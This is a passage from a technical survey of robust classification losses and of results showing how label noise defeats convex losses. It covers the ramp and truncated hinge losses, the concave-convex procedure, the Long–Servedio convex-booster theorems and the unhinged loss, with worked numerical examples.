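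Machine learning researchers mostly started from the hinge loss. The statistician Xiaotong Shen and colleagues introduced ψ-learning in 2003 to get closer to counting errors. A common form of their loss is 2 for every misclassified point and falls linearly to 0 at z = 1, so it is twice the ramp loss. Collobert and colleagues used a family of ramp losses that equal the hinge loss for margins above s and stay at 1 − s below it. Setting s = 0 gives the ramp loss with a cap of 1. Yichao Wu and Yufeng Liu studied the same family in 2007 under the name truncated hinge loss.

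Hamed Masnadi-Shirazi and Nuno Vasconcelos proposed the Savage loss in 2008, deriving it from a theory of how to reward honest probability forecasts. The loss is the squared difference between the label, coded as 0 or 1, and the probability that a logistic model predicts. Davies and Gather's estimator with a breakdown point near 1 uses the same loss plus a small penalty.

AdaBoost's exponential loss puts more and more weight on mislabelled points. Yoav Freund's BrownBoost, from 1999, addresses this weakness. It runs for a total time fixed in advance. With time r remaining, it gives the most weight to points whose margin is near −r and very little to points with margins far below that, so it effectively stops fitting them.

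In 2010, Nan Ding and S. V. N. Vishwanathan published t-logistic regression, which replaces the exponential in the logistic model with a function that has a heavier tail. A number t between 1 and 2 controls how heavy the tail is. The resulting loss is nonconvex, but it grows like a logarithm and so is still unbounded.

| Loss | φ(z) | Upper limit | Steepness for very negative z |
|---|---|---|---|
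| Bianco and Yohai | ℓ − ℓ²/(2k) up to ℓ = k, then k/2, plus a correction | k/2 | almost 0 |
| Croux and Haesbroeck | slope e^(−√ℓ) in ℓ for ℓ above 0.5, plus a correction | about 1.9 | about e^(−√\|z\|) |
| ψ-learning | 2·min(1, max(0, 1 − z)) | 2 | 0 |
| Truncated hinge | min(1 − s, max(0, 1 − z)) | 1 − s | 0 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)², up to the scale of z | 1 | about 2e^z |
| BrownBoost | 1 − erf((z + r)/√T) | 2 | proportional to e^(−(z + r)²/T) |
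| t-logistic | about log(1 + (t − 1)\|z\|)/(t − 1) for very negative z | none | about 1/((t − 1)\|z\|) |

(Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.)

A point's pull on w fades as the point moves away only if the loss's steepness falls faster than the distance grows. When w has length 1 and a misclassified point moves straight away from the boundary, its pull under Croux and Haesbroeck's loss is about 0.42 at distance 10 and 0.005 at distance 100. Under t-logistic loss with t = 1.5, the pull is about 1.7 at distance 10 and levels off near 2. This loss grows without limit, and Zhao and colleagues proved that one outlier can turn w by 90 degrees under any such loss. Under t-logistic loss, though, the outlier must be much further away than under logistic loss.

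None of these losses removes the pull of a distant point that lies close to the boundary. The ramp loss has a steepness of 1 for every z between 0 and 1, so a point in that strip at distance 1,000 from the origin exerts a pull of 1,000 on w. Croux and Haesbroeck therefore also considered a version of their estimator that gives less weight to points in unusual positions.

### The concave-convex procedure

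The usual way to train with ramp loss relies on writing it as the difference of two hinges:

min(1, max(0, 1 − z)) = max(0, 1 − z) − max(0, −z).

The first term is convex, and the second, with its minus sign, is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upward. The concave-convex procedure, a general method that Alan Yuille and Anand Rangarajan described in 2002, replaces the concave part with its tangent at the current fit and minimizes the resulting convex function. It then draws a new tangent at the new fit and repeats.

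For the ramp loss, the tangent is 0 for a point with a positive margin and z for a point with a negative one. Adding z to the hinge loss gives max(1, z), so each round is simple:

1. List the points that the current fit misclassifies.
2. Fit again, charging the points on the list max(1, z) and all other points the usual hinge loss.
3. Stop if the list has not changed. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

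A point on the list has the same loss at any margin below 1, so it doesn't affect the new fit however far away it is. Each refit is an ordinary SVM problem with slightly different constraints that a standard solver can handle.

The total ramp loss never increases between rounds. A tangent to a concave function lies on or above it, so the convex function in step 2 is never below the ramp loss, and the two are equal at the current fit. Lowering the convex function therefore lowers the ramp loss at least as much. Collobert and colleagues show that the procedure stops after a finite number of rounds, because there are only finitely many possible lists. It may still stop at a local minimum.

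### The ramp loss on twenty-one points

The earlier example has ten positives at +1, ten negatives at −1 and a mislabelled negative at L, which is set to 30 here. The smallest possible total ramp loss is 1, because no linear classifier gets all 21 points right and each misclassified point has a loss of 1. The fit w = 1, b = 0 reaches this minimum, since the clean points have zero loss and the far point has a loss of 1. Any other fit with a total loss of 1 also classifies every clean point correctly, because the ten clean points in each class share a position and misclassifying them would add 10 to the loss.

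At this distance the hinge fit is w = 0, b = −1, which predicts "negative" everywhere. Collobert and colleagues started from the hinge fit by default. If the procedure starts there, the list consists of the ten positives, each with a margin of −1. In the next round, each of them adds at least 1 to the total loss whatever the fit, so the total cannot fall below 10. The current fit already achieves 10, because the eleven negatives add nothing. The other fits with a total of 10 also get every positive wrong, so the list stays the same and the procedure stops at a loss of 10 instead of 1.

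If the procedure instead starts from w = 1, b = 0, the list contains only the far point, which no longer affects the fit. The lowest possible total in the next round is 1, and the current fit achieves it, so the procedure keeps the right answer.

Both outcomes occur because the ramp loss is flat for misclassified points. Such a point has zero gradient and so doesn't move the fit, whether it is an outlier or a clean point that a bad starting fit gets wrong. Gradient descent would stay at w = 0, b = −1 for the same reason.

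Starting from the hinge fit can still help when the outlier has moved the boundary without pushing it past the clean points. With the SVM penalty, C = 1 and L = 18.3, the hinge fit is w = 0.7, b = −0.3, which puts the boundary at 0.43. This fit misclassifies only the outlier, and one round of the procedure brings the boundary back to 0. At L = 18.6, the hinge fit misclassifies the positives, and the procedure cannot recover them.

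Another option is to start from a hinge fit to a random subset of the data. Collobert and colleagues did this to save time, but it can also leave out the outlier. A random third of the 21 points excludes the far one with probability 2/3, and almost every subset that excludes it gives the starting fit w = 1, b = 0. One can repeat this with several subsets and keep the result with the lowest ramp loss, which here is 1 rather than 10. This works less well with more outliers, because few subsets exclude them all. If a large dataset has ten outliers, a random third excludes all of them only about 2 percent of the time.

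### Why no method finds the best fit in general

Minimizing ramp loss is hard for the same reason as minimizing the number of training errors. The ramp loss of a point is never below its 0-1 loss. Multiplying w and b by a large enough number gives every correctly classified point a margin of at least 1, where its ramp loss is zero, and leaves the misclassified points at a loss of 1. Without a penalty on w, the smallest total ramp loss therefore equals the smallest possible number of training errors, which is NP-hard to find.

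Even approximately minimizing the ramp loss can be hard. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved that finding a classifier with an error rate clearly below one half is NP-hard, even when a nearly perfect classifier exists. Since the average ramp loss is at least the error rate, an efficient method that always brought the loss clearly below one half in such cases would solve this problem. These worst-case results leave open whether an efficient method can succeed on well-behaved data. A 2020 theorem on the sigmoid loss, another bounded loss, concerns such data.

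With few features, exhaustive search is possible. One can move the best boundary until it touches as many data points as there are features, without changing which points it gets right, so it is enough to check every set of that size. With one feature and 21 points there are only 21 sets, but with 10 features and 1,000 points there are about 2.6 × 10²³. In 2011, J. Paul Brooks wrote the ramp-loss SVM as an integer program, with a binary variable for whether each point's loss is capped. Integer programming software can rule out many combinations at once, but its running time can still grow exponentially.

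In 2006, Linli Xu, Koby Crammer and Dale Schuurmans proposed a convex relaxation that drops the yes-or-no requirement. They gave each point a variable v between 0 and 1 and defined its loss as v times its hinge loss plus 1 − v. For a fixed classifier, this loss is smallest when v = 1 if the hinge loss is below 1 and v = 0 otherwise, which gives exactly the ramp loss. Minimizing over v and the classifier's weights together is not a convex problem because the two are multiplied. The relaxation replaces their products with new variables that satisfy weaker, convex constraints. A solver can then find the global minimum from any starting point, but this is the minimum of a different problem and may not give the best ramp-loss fit.

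Such relaxations are also slow to solve. For the related task of training an SVM with unlabelled points, Collobert and colleagues estimate that the running time grows with at least the fourth power of the number of points, which limits the relaxations to a few hundred points.

Zhang, Xiu and Qi (2026), in *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines*, study an SVM that assigns the same fixed loss to every point with a margin below 1. They prove that, for suitable settings, a local minimum of this SVM is also a local minimum of the ramp-loss SVM. Under certain conditions, it is also the limit of hinge fits in which each point has its own weight. They consider it unlikely that a single weight shared by all points would be enough. In the 21-point example, halving the weight of the far point at L = 30 changes the total hinge loss from 20 + 11w to 20 − 4.5w, and the best fit returns to w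 = 1, b = 0. However, it is hard to know which point to give the smaller weight.

### The case for convex losses

Before Collobert and colleagues published their method, Christmann and Steinwart (2004) had argued in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* that convex losses were already robust. They gave conditions under which the influence function exists and is bounded. Their special cases include SVMs, kernel logistic regression, least squares and the AdaBoost loss.

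The argument is about kernel methods, which map each input x to a feature vector Φ(x) and fit a linear classifier with weights w to these vectors by minimizing the average loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖². The kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). For the popular Gaussian kernel, K(x, x) = 1 for every x, so every feature vector has length 1, no matter how far away the adversary places the input.

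*Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function* (Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens, 2008) restates a 2007 theorem by Christmann and Steinwart on how a single point influences a regression fit. The influence function depends on the point through the slope of the loss there multiplied by the point's feature vector, so the influence is bounded if both are bounded. *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression* (Christmann and Van Messem) extends this kind of result to losses with corners by using a different notion of derivative.

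For classification, even a loss with unlimited slope can satisfy the condition. The best fit can't have a higher regularized loss than w = 0, where the exponential loss is 1, so λ‖w‖² is at most 1 and no margin can be below −1/√λ. This bounds the slope, but the bound can be very large. With λ = 0.01, the lowest possible margin is −10, where the exponential loss has a steepness of about 22,000.

For the hinge and logistic losses, whose steepness never exceeds 1, one can also bound the effect of a given share of corrupted data. Suppose all feature vectors have length at most 1 and, for simplicity, that there is no separate intercept. Replacing a share η of the data changes the average pull by at most 2η. The penalty pulls back with an additional force of 2λ for each unit that w moves, so w moves by at most

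2η/(2λ) = η/λ.

The prediction f(x) therefore changes by at most η/λ at any input, wherever the outliers are. This bound does not apply to the linear classifiers in the earlier examples, because a linear kernel has K(x, x) = ‖x‖², which is unbounded.

But the guarantee can be too weak to protect the predictions. An SVM with C = 1 and 1,000 training points corresponds to λ = 0.0005. The bound then limits the change in f(x) from corrupting 1% of the points only to 20, while a clean point needs a margin of just 1 to have no hinge loss.

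Rescaling the inputs does not solve the problem for linear classifiers. If we divide the positions in the 21-point example by 30, every input lies within distance 1 of the origin and the bound applies. But the clean points are now at ±1/30, so w must be 30 to give them a margin of 1. The penalty for this fit is 900λ. Since w = 0 has an average hinge loss of 1, the fit can have a lower objective than w = 0 only if λ is below 1/900. With η = 1/21, the bound then allows w to move by more than 42, which is enough to reverse its sign, so the classifier can still fail even though its influence function is bounded.

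Christmann and Steinwart's result is therefore compatible with the failures of convex losses, because a finite bound on the influence function does not guarantee that f(x) keeps its sign. They also studied the maxbias, the largest change in f that a given share of contamination can cause, but it does not measure the number of errors either.

### Accuracy in experiments

Collobert and colleagues used the ramp loss to reduce the number of support vectors, the training points that the solver must keep in memory and the classifier must use for each prediction. Every misclassified training point becomes a support vector under hinge loss, but not under ramp loss with s = 0.

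One test used 7,329 images of handwritten digits, with 10 percent label noise, to train classifiers to distinguish 0 from the other digits. The hinge loss and the ramp loss both gave a test error of 0.5 percent, but the hinge fit needed 3,317 support vectors and the ramp fit only 601. On a census dataset with 32,562 training points and no added noise, the error was 15.1 percent with the hinge loss and 15.0 percent with the ramp loss. So the hinge loss worked well despite this amount of label noise, and the ramp loss mainly saved computation.

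Work on ψ-learning showed that, under an assumption about the data, a classifier trained with a bounded loss can approach the best possible error rate quickly as the sample grows. By 2006 Ingo Steinwart and Clint Scovel had proved comparable rates for the hinge loss under similar assumptions, and Collobert and colleagues concluded that non-convex losses were no longer certain to be more accurate.

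Experiments from 2026 show similarly small differences. The hybrid truncated loss of Yang and colleagues is 0 for z above 1, rises in a straight line to 0.8 at z = 1/3, and then curves smoothly to a cap of 1 at z = 0. They flipped up to 10 percent of the labels in two medical and credit datasets, with these accuracies:

| | Breast cancer, no flips | Breast cancer, 10% flipped | Australian credit, no flips | Australian credit, 10% flipped |
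|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 96.92% | 87.26% | 85.51% | 78.55% |
| Ramp | 96.39% | 87.85% | 85.51% | 78.55% |
| Hybrid truncated | 97.22% | 88.29% | 86.09% | 78.84% |

With 10 percent of labels flipped, the new loss beats the hinge loss by 1 percentage point on one dataset and 0.3 on the other. Most of the drop from the first column to the second probably comes from wrong labels in the test data. A classifier that is right 96.92 percent of the time would score 87.5 percent if a tenth of the test labels were flipped, which is almost exactly the hinge loss's score.

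Yang and colleagues also report training times, which depend heavily on the solver. On artificial data with 30,000 points per class, half of them used for training, the concave-convex procedure took 2,886 seconds and the hinge SVM took 2.5 seconds. Their own method, which works on a small subset of the points at each step, took 0.03 seconds. Collobert and colleagues, however, had trained with the concave-convex procedure in less than twice the time a hinge SVM needed.

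In *Robust support vector model based on bounded asymmetric elastic net loss*, Du and Yang (2026) tested a higher noise level. Their loss has the form 1 − 1/(1 + a·h), where h is an unbounded convex loss and a is a constant. They minimize it by alternating between weighting each point in proportion to 1/(1 + a·h)² and solving the weighted convex problem. With a = 1, a point with h = 9 gets a hundredth of the weight of a point with h = 0.

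They flipped 25 percent of the labels in 15 datasets. With linear classifiers, one of the largest differences between the bounded loss and the hinge loss was on a diabetes dataset, where the bounded loss gave 68.4 percent accuracy and the hinge loss 63.4 percent. On a dataset of raisin varieties, the bounded loss gave 87.3 percent and the hinge loss 87.1 percent, compared with 87.2 percent for the hinge loss with no labels flipped.

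Du and Yang also give a proof that their method has a bounded influence function, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that the slope of the loss goes to zero whenever x goes to infinity. With two or more features, this fails for a point that moves away parallel to the boundary, because its z stays the same.

These experiments test the hinge loss under conditions where it does comparatively well. Both studies flipped labels at random, which is far weaker than an attack that places mislabelled points at chosen positions, and Yang and colleagues also scaled every feature to lie between −1 and 1. Bounded losses are designed for groups of mislabelled points far on the wrong side of the boundary, and neither study added such a group to the benchmark data.

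### When more data removes the error

There are precise results on what bounding the loss achieves in the simpler problem of estimating a centre. An M-estimator picks the centre that minimizes the sum of a loss applied to each observation's distance from it. The median is an M-estimator whose loss is the distance itself. Tukey's estimator uses a loss that is roughly quadratic near zero and constant beyond a cutoff.

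Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, asked which of these estimators are consistent, meaning that they converge to the true centre as the sample grows while the share of outliers stays fixed. The median and Huber's estimator, which have convex losses, are not consistent if the outliers lie on one side. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the data lay far to the right, the median's shift to 0.14 therefore does not shrink as the sample grows.

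Tukey's estimator converges to the true centre under two main conditions. The nearest outlier must move further and further away as the sample grows, and the share of good observations must exceed 1/(2 − q), where q is the average loss of the good observations divided by the maximum loss. For normal data with a known spread and the usual cutoff of 4.685 standard deviations, q is about 0.12, so the estimator can converge with up to about 47 percent outliers.

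In practice the spread is unknown, and the standard robust estimates of it are inconsistent. One of them, the median absolute deviation, is about 14 percent too high in the example with a tenth of the data far to the right. Tukey's estimator still converges despite this error, but the error invalidates the usual confidence intervals. Klooster and Nielsen report that least trimmed squares, which leaves out the worst-fitting observations, performs better.

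The outliers' distance matters as much as the bound on the loss. If the same tenth of the data is at 3, inside the cutoff, Tukey's estimate converges to about 0.17, slightly worse than the median's 0.14.

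## 2008 to 2012: Proofs that every convex loss can fail

In 2004, Christmann and Steinwart defended convex losses using the influence function, a measure of robustness that does not count a classifier's errors. Long and Servedio (2008) looked at errors instead in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, and proved that random label flips, at any rate above zero, can make a classifier trained with a convex loss no better than coin-tossing on data that it would classify perfectly without the flips.

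### Convex potentials

Philip Long and Rocco Servedio asked whether a better choice of convex loss could make boosting work well on noisy data. A booster such as AdaBoost takes a set of weak rules, each of which gives every input a score between −1 and 1, and classifies by a weighted sum of the scores. With the scores as features, this is a linear classifier without an intercept. Researchers usually attributed AdaBoost's poor performance on noisy data to its exponential loss, and some had built boosters with losses that grow more slowly as the margin becomes more negative. LogitBoost uses the logistic loss, and MadaBoost uses a loss equal to e^(−z) for positive margins and 1 − z for negative ones.

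Their theorem covers every loss φ that is a convex potential, which means that

- φ is convex, never increases and has a continuous slope;
- the slope at 0 is negative, and φ(z) approaches 0 as z grows.

The exponential, logistic and MadaBoost losses qualify. The squared loss does not qualify because it rises for z above 1, and the hinge loss does not because its slope jumps at z = 1.

### Four points

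The dataset has two features and four points, all of them positive:

- a "large margin" example at (1, 0);
- a "puller" at (γ, 5γ);
- two "penalizers", both at (γ, −γ).

The classifier w = (1, 0) gets all four right, and the nearest points lie at distance γ from its boundary. Long and Servedio first fix the loss and the noise rate, then choose γ, which is always below 1/6.

If each label flips with probability η, a point whose margin is z under its true label has an average loss of

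(1 − η)φ(z) + ηφ(−z).

The hinge loss is the easiest to work out by hand, and it also fails on these points, although the theorem does not cover it. With η = 0.1, a point's average hinge loss falls until its margin z reaches 1, then rises by 0.1 for each further unit because the loss on the flipped copies keeps growing. The average loss for every point is therefore lowest at a margin of 1, compared with log 9, or about 2.2, under logistic loss.

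Now let γ = 0.05. The large-margin example reaches its preferred margin when the first weight is 1, but the other three points then have a margin of only 0.05. Raising the first weight to 20 would give them the margin they need, at the price of a very large loss on the flipped copies of the large-margin example. Raising the second weight avoids that price, because the large-margin example has a 0 as its second feature. Each unit of second weight adds 0.25 to the puller's margin and takes 0.05 from each penalizer's, which is a net gain. The average losses are:

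| Weights | Large-margin example | Puller | Both penalizers | Total | Points it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.92 | 3.08 | none |
| (20, 0) | 2.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.70 | none |
| (1, 3.8) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.22 | 2.62 | both penalizers |

The last row is the best fit, and it misclassifies half of the data. The penalizers have a margin of −0.14, barely on the wrong side, so each of these errors adds little to the loss. Long and Servedio describe the learner as choosing between many errors with small losses and a few with large ones.

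The proof for a general convex potential uses a dataset whose best fit has a second weight exactly 1 + γ times the first, just enough to misclassify the penalizers. A fit is best if the slope of the total loss is zero with respect to both weights. Balancing the puller against the penalizers makes the slope zero for the second weight. The flipped copies of the large-margin example push the first weight down, and the three small points push it up. The downward push is stronger when γ is close to 0, because the small points then have almost no effect, and the upward push is stronger when γ is large. All the slopes are continuous, so the two pushes cancel at some γ in between.

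The required γ depends on the noise rate. Solving the same equations for logistic loss shows that it fails on the four points when γ is below about 0.057 with 10 percent of labels flipped, or below about 0.0085 with 1 percent flipped. The theorem guarantees a bad dataset for every noise rate, but not necessarily the same dataset for all of them. Long and Servedio note that convex boosters might still tolerate noise at a rate that depends on γ.

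The example can be extended so that an intercept doesn't help. All four points are positive, so a classifier with an intercept could get them right by answering "positive" everywhere. Adding a mirror image of each point, at −x with a negative label, rules this out. For any w, the convex loss on a point and its image together is lowest when the intercept is 0, so the best fit is the same as before and still gets half of the points wrong.

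### Stopping early and limiting the weights

In the journal version (2010), Long and Servedio also consider two common safeguards against overfitting. The first is early stopping, which limits boosting to a fixed number of rounds. Each round adjusts the weight of a single rule. Rotating the four points around the origin rotates the best fit by the same angle, so the dataset can be rotated until the bad fit uses only one of the two features. The booster then picks that feature and reaches the bad fit in its first round, before early stopping can have any effect.

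The other safeguard is to cap the sum of the absolute weights at some constant C. The construction against it places a positive point at (2γ, −γ) with slightly more than half of the total weight and another at (−γ, 2γ) with the rest. Equal weights on the two features would classify both correctly. But for any fixed C, one can choose γ so small that every permitted fit has margins very close to 0, where any smooth loss is almost a straight line. Minimizing the loss then amounts to maximizing the average margin. Because the first point is slightly heavier, the booster puts all its weight on the first feature and misclassifies the second point. The same calculation gives the same result on clean data, so the failure comes from a cap that is too tight for the margin and does not require label noise.

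### An experiment with 21 features

The theorem uses rules with graded scores, whereas many boosters use rules that only answer +1 or −1. Long and Servedio tested such rules in an experiment with 100 datasets of 4,000 examples. Each example had 21 features with values of +1 or −1:

| Group | Examples | Features 1 to 11 that match the true label | Features 12 to 21 that match it |
|---|---|---|---|
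| Large margin | 1,000 | 11 | 10 |
| Pullers | 1,000 | 11 | 0 |
| Penalizers | 2,000 | 5 | 6 |

At least 11 of the 21 features match the true label in every example, so a majority vote of all 21 features is always right. A vote of only the first 11 gets every penalizer wrong. Long and Servedio flipped each label with probability 0.1 and ran each booster for 100 rounds. The average training error was 33 percent for AdaBoost, 30 percent for LogitBoost and 27 percent for MadaBoost. The majority vote of all 21 features would have had an error of about 10 percent, because it would have disagreed only with the flipped labels.

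The three boosters did much worse than the best available fit but better than random guessing. Their ranking matches the steepness of their losses for bad mistakes, though the gaps between them are small compared with how far all three are from 10 percent.

Some boosters tolerate random label flips. They build a branching program instead of a single weighted vote, sending inputs down different paths and applying different rules along the way. Long and Servedio point out that such a booster classifies the four points perfectly at any noise rate clearly below one quarter.

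### Getting nearly everything wrong

If an adversary can choose which points to corrupt, a classifier trained with a convex loss can do much worse than random guessing. Ben-David and colleagues showed this with a distribution that has a single feature. A share η of the data consists of outliers, half at −1 with a positive label and half at +1 with a negative label. The clean points are much closer to zero, with positives at M and negatives at −M. A boundary at 0 classifies everything correctly except the outliers.

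Let η = 0.05. The distribution is symmetric, so the best intercept is 0, and the average hinge loss of f(x) = wx is

0.95·max(0, 1 − wM) + 0.05·max(0, 1 + w).

As w increases from 0 to 1/M, the first term falls at a rate of 0.95M and the second rises at a rate of 0.05. If M is above 1/19, the first term falls faster than the second rises, and training finds the right classifier. If M is below 1/19, any positive w has a higher loss than w = 0, and the minimum is at a negative w. With M = 0.05, for instance, the loss is 1.05 at w = 20, where all the clean points have a margin of 1. It is 1 at w = 0 and reaches its minimum of 0.9975 at w = −1. This negative w reverses the classifier, so it gets only the outliers right and has an error rate of 95 percent.

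Other convex losses have the same threshold here. For a loss φ with a negative slope at 0, the slope of the average loss at w = 0 is

φ′(0)·(0.95M − 0.05),

which is positive whenever M is below 1/19. A convex function that is rising at 0 has its minimum to the left of 0, so the best w is negative. The argument needs nothing from φ except convexity and its slope at a single point. It breaks down for the ramp loss, whose best fit keeps every clean point on the correct side, with a total loss of 0.05.

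With a smaller η, the error rate of the reversed classifier is even closer to 100 percent if M is small enough. A guarantee for convex losses therefore has to depend on the margin as well as the corruption rate.

### What a margin guarantees

Suppose every input lies within distance 1 of the origin, and some classifier with weights of length B gives all but a share η of the points a margin of at least 1. Those points are then at least γ = 1/B from its boundary. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the error rate of the best hinge fit is at most

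(B + 1)η.

The proof is short. If the good classifier's boundary passes through the origin, no point has a margin below −B, so none has a hinge loss above B + 1. Only a share η of the points have any loss, so the classifier's average loss is at most (B + 1)η. The best hinge fit has an average loss no higher than this, and its error rate can't exceed its average loss, so its error rate is also at most (B + 1)η.

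With a margin of 0.1 and 1 percent corruption, the error rate is guaranteed to be at most 11 percent. With the same corruption and a margin of 0.01, the bound is 101 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

Switching to another convex loss cannot help much, because Ben-David and colleagues also proved that no convex loss can guarantee an error rate below the smaller of (B + 1)η/2 and one half. In the example with a margin of 0.1 and 1 percent corruption, this limit is 5.5 percent.

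A distribution of the type they use shows where the factor comes from. In it, 94 percent of the data are positives at 0.1, 5 percent are negatives at −0.1, and the remaining 1 percent are outliers at −1 with a positive label. The right boundary is at 0. If a fit has its boundary exactly at −0.1, we can raise f(−0.1) slightly while keeping f(0.1) the same. Since f is a straight line, f(−1) rises 5.5 times as fast. The loss from the 5 percent at −0.1 increases at a rate of 0.05 times the steepness of the loss function at z = 0. The loss from the outliers decreases at a rate of at least 0.01 × 5.5 = 0.055 times that same steepness, because they have negative margins and a convex loss is at least as steep there. The change therefore lowers the total loss, so the best fit classifies the points at −0.1 as positive, and 1 percent of outliers causes a 5 percent error rate.

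The hinge loss's guarantee is therefore within a factor of 2 of the best that any convex loss can offer. For the squared hinge loss, Ben-David and colleagues constructed distributions on which the error rate is at least η(B − 1)²/128, up to a ceiling of one eighth. For the exponential loss, the error rate can be at least η(e^B − 1)/(2(e² − 1)), with the same ceiling. If the margin is 0.05 and one point in a million is corrupt, the hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most 0.0021 percent, while the exponential loss can have an error rate of 12.5 percent. For the squared hinge loss, the difference appears at smaller margins. With a margin of 0.001 and the same corruption rate, its error rate can reach 0.78 percent, against at most 0.1 percent for the hinge loss. The lower limit for logistic loss grows in proportion to B, as it does for the hinge loss.

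All of these examples put many clean points very close to the boundary and a few corrupted points far from it. They don't show how convex losses perform on better-behaved data. For such data, later researchers found a lower bound in the Gaussian case and conditions under which the hinge loss succeeds.

### The limit under malicious noise

At about the same time, Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, proved a similar limit for the malicious noise model, where the adversary chooses both the positions and the labels of the corrupted points. At a noise rate of 16εγ, a learner that minimizes a convex loss fails to keep its error rate on clean data below a target ε, however large the sample. Adding a penalty that sums a convex function of each weight, such as the usual penalty on ‖w‖², does not help.

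In the 2008 theorem, the noise rate is fixed first, and the margin is then chosen small enough to make the convex loss fail. Here the margin is fixed first, and the question is how much noise the learner can tolerate at that margin. An adversary can imitate random label flips, but the earlier theorem does not imply this one because the order is different.

For a target error of 5 percent and a margin of 0.01, convex losses fail at a noise rate of 0.8 percent. Ben-David and colleagues' bound has a much sharper constant. By their formulas, the hinge loss guarantees 5 percent error up to a corruption rate of about 0.05 percent, and no convex loss can guarantee it above about 0.1 percent. Kearns and Li's limit for all learners, ε/(1 + ε), is 4.8 percent. Much of the gap between the limits for convex losses and for all learners might be due to computational difficulty or the lack of assumptions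 about the data, so convexity may not explain all of it.

Convexity accounts for some of the difficulty, because Long and Servedio also found an efficient algorithm that tolerates more noise. It draws about log(1/γ) random linear classifiers through the origin and takes their majority vote. Such a vote is usually useless, but with a small, non-negligible probability it beats random guessing by an amount proportional to γ√log(1/γ). In each round, the algorithm generates many of these votes, tests them on the data and keeps the best. It then combines the best votes from successive rounds using a booster that never multiplies a training point's weight by more than about 1/ε.

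The adversary has no influence on how the algorithm draws the random classifiers. It can only distort the tests, and the cap on the weights limits the corrupted points to a share of about η/ε. The algorithm works as long as this share is smaller than the advantage over coin-tossing, so it tolerates a noise rate proportional to

εγ√log(1/γ).

The gain over convex losses is modest because the square root is only about 2.6 even at a margin of 0.001. The final classifier is also a vote over votes, so its boundary is no longer a single straight one.

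### Whether the linear model is to blame

Researchers have often summarized the 2008 theorem as "noise defeats all convex boosters". In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argue that this summary omits the linear classifier, which they say causes the failure, rather than the loss or the boosting algorithm.

In 2006 Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe had proved that minimizing a convex loss with a negative slope at 0 gives the lowest possible error rate if the learner can choose among all functions. Such a learner sets the value of f separately at each input. Random flips leave the true label in the majority at every input, so f always gets the right sign. A linear classifier can't set its values separately, so on the four points it cannot give the large-margin example a moderate value of f without giving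 the other points tiny ones.

In the preprint of *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), Mansour and colleagues describe a booster that can train decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear classifiers with the same losses. A decision tree divides the inputs into regions, called leaves, and makes one prediction for each. If a share p of the points in a leaf are positive, random flips change the share to η + (1 − 2η)p, which is on the same side of one half as p, so the leaf's prediction stays the same. In experiments on the four points with four losses, the linear classifiers dropped to 50 percent accuracy once γ was small enough, while the trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers stayed at 100 percent.

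These experiments are an easy test for a tree. All four points are positive, so a tree with a single leaf classifies them perfectly. The argument about leaves is more general, but it assumes that the learner is trained on the whole distribution rather than a sample. In a leaf with three training points of the same class, there is a 2.8 percent chance that at least two labels flip when η = 0.1. A tree that gives every training point its own leaf reproduces all the wrong labels. Avoiding this takes more data than a linear classifier needs. The argument also assumes that the flips are random, since an adversary could concentrate them in a few leaves.

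The two sides agree on the mathematics, and the theorem stands for linear classifiers. Long and Servedio had already remarked that a richer set of functions would let the learner incur the same loss on every error. Mansour and colleagues accept that someone who wants a linear classifier, perhaps because it is easy to interpret, may have to give up convex losses.

### A convex loss that ignores random flips

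Convex potentials can't be negative, and some convex losses avoid the 2008 theorem by violating this condition. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, studied the simplest of them, the "unhinged" loss

φ(z) = 1 − z.

The unhinged loss is the hinge loss without its floor at zero, so it keeps falling as the margin grows. A learner must limit the length of the weight vector w, because otherwise the loss has no minimum.

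The unhinged loss satisfies a symmetry condition, φ(z) + φ(−z) = K, where K is a constant, in this case 2. For any such loss, replacing φ(−z) with K − φ(z) in the formula for the average loss under random flips gives

(1 − η)φ(z) + ηφ(−z) = (1 − 2η)φ(z) + ηK.

The flips multiply the loss by a positive number and add a constant, and neither changes which fit is best. This holds for every dataset and every noise rate below one half, and training does not require the rate as an input.

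Several bounded losses also satisfy the condition, including the hinge loss truncated at 2. But van Rooyen and colleagues show that the unhinged loss is the only convex loss that does, up to scaling and shifting. The condition requires φ(−z) = K − φ(z). If φ is convex, the left side is convex and the right side is concave, so φ must be a straight line.

Minimizing the unhinged loss without an intercept gives a w in the direction of the average of y·x over the training data. For the four points, this direction is (1 + 3γ, 3γ), which classifies all of them correctly at any noise rate. The unhinged loss is therefore a convex loss that succeeds on the dataset where every convex potential fails.

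But the guarantee is only that random noise makes the result no worse, and the result may be bad even without noise. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, give a noise-free example with three positive points. A quarter of the data is at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ). The classifier w = (1, 0) gets everything right with a margin of γ. For γ = 0.05, the average of the data is about (0.29, 0.20). Used as the classifier, it gives the points at (0.05, −0.1) a value of 0.29 × 0.05 − 0.20 × 0.1, or about −0.006, so it misclassifies half the data. The error rate is the same for every γ below 0.0901. The hinge loss would classify all the data correctly.

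The unhinged loss fails here because increasing the margin lowers it as much for a point that is already classified correctly as for one that is misclassified. The two distant points therefore outweigh the half of the data near the boundary. Long and Servedio add that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, where it behaves much like naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier.

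The squared loss is similar. Expanding (1 − z)² gives 1 − 2z + z², and a flipped label changes only the middle term. Random flips therefore multiply w and b by 1 − 2η on average, which leaves the boundary where it was. But on the four points with γ = 0.05, least squares gives weights of about (1.13, 2.10) even without noise, so it misclassifies both penalizers.

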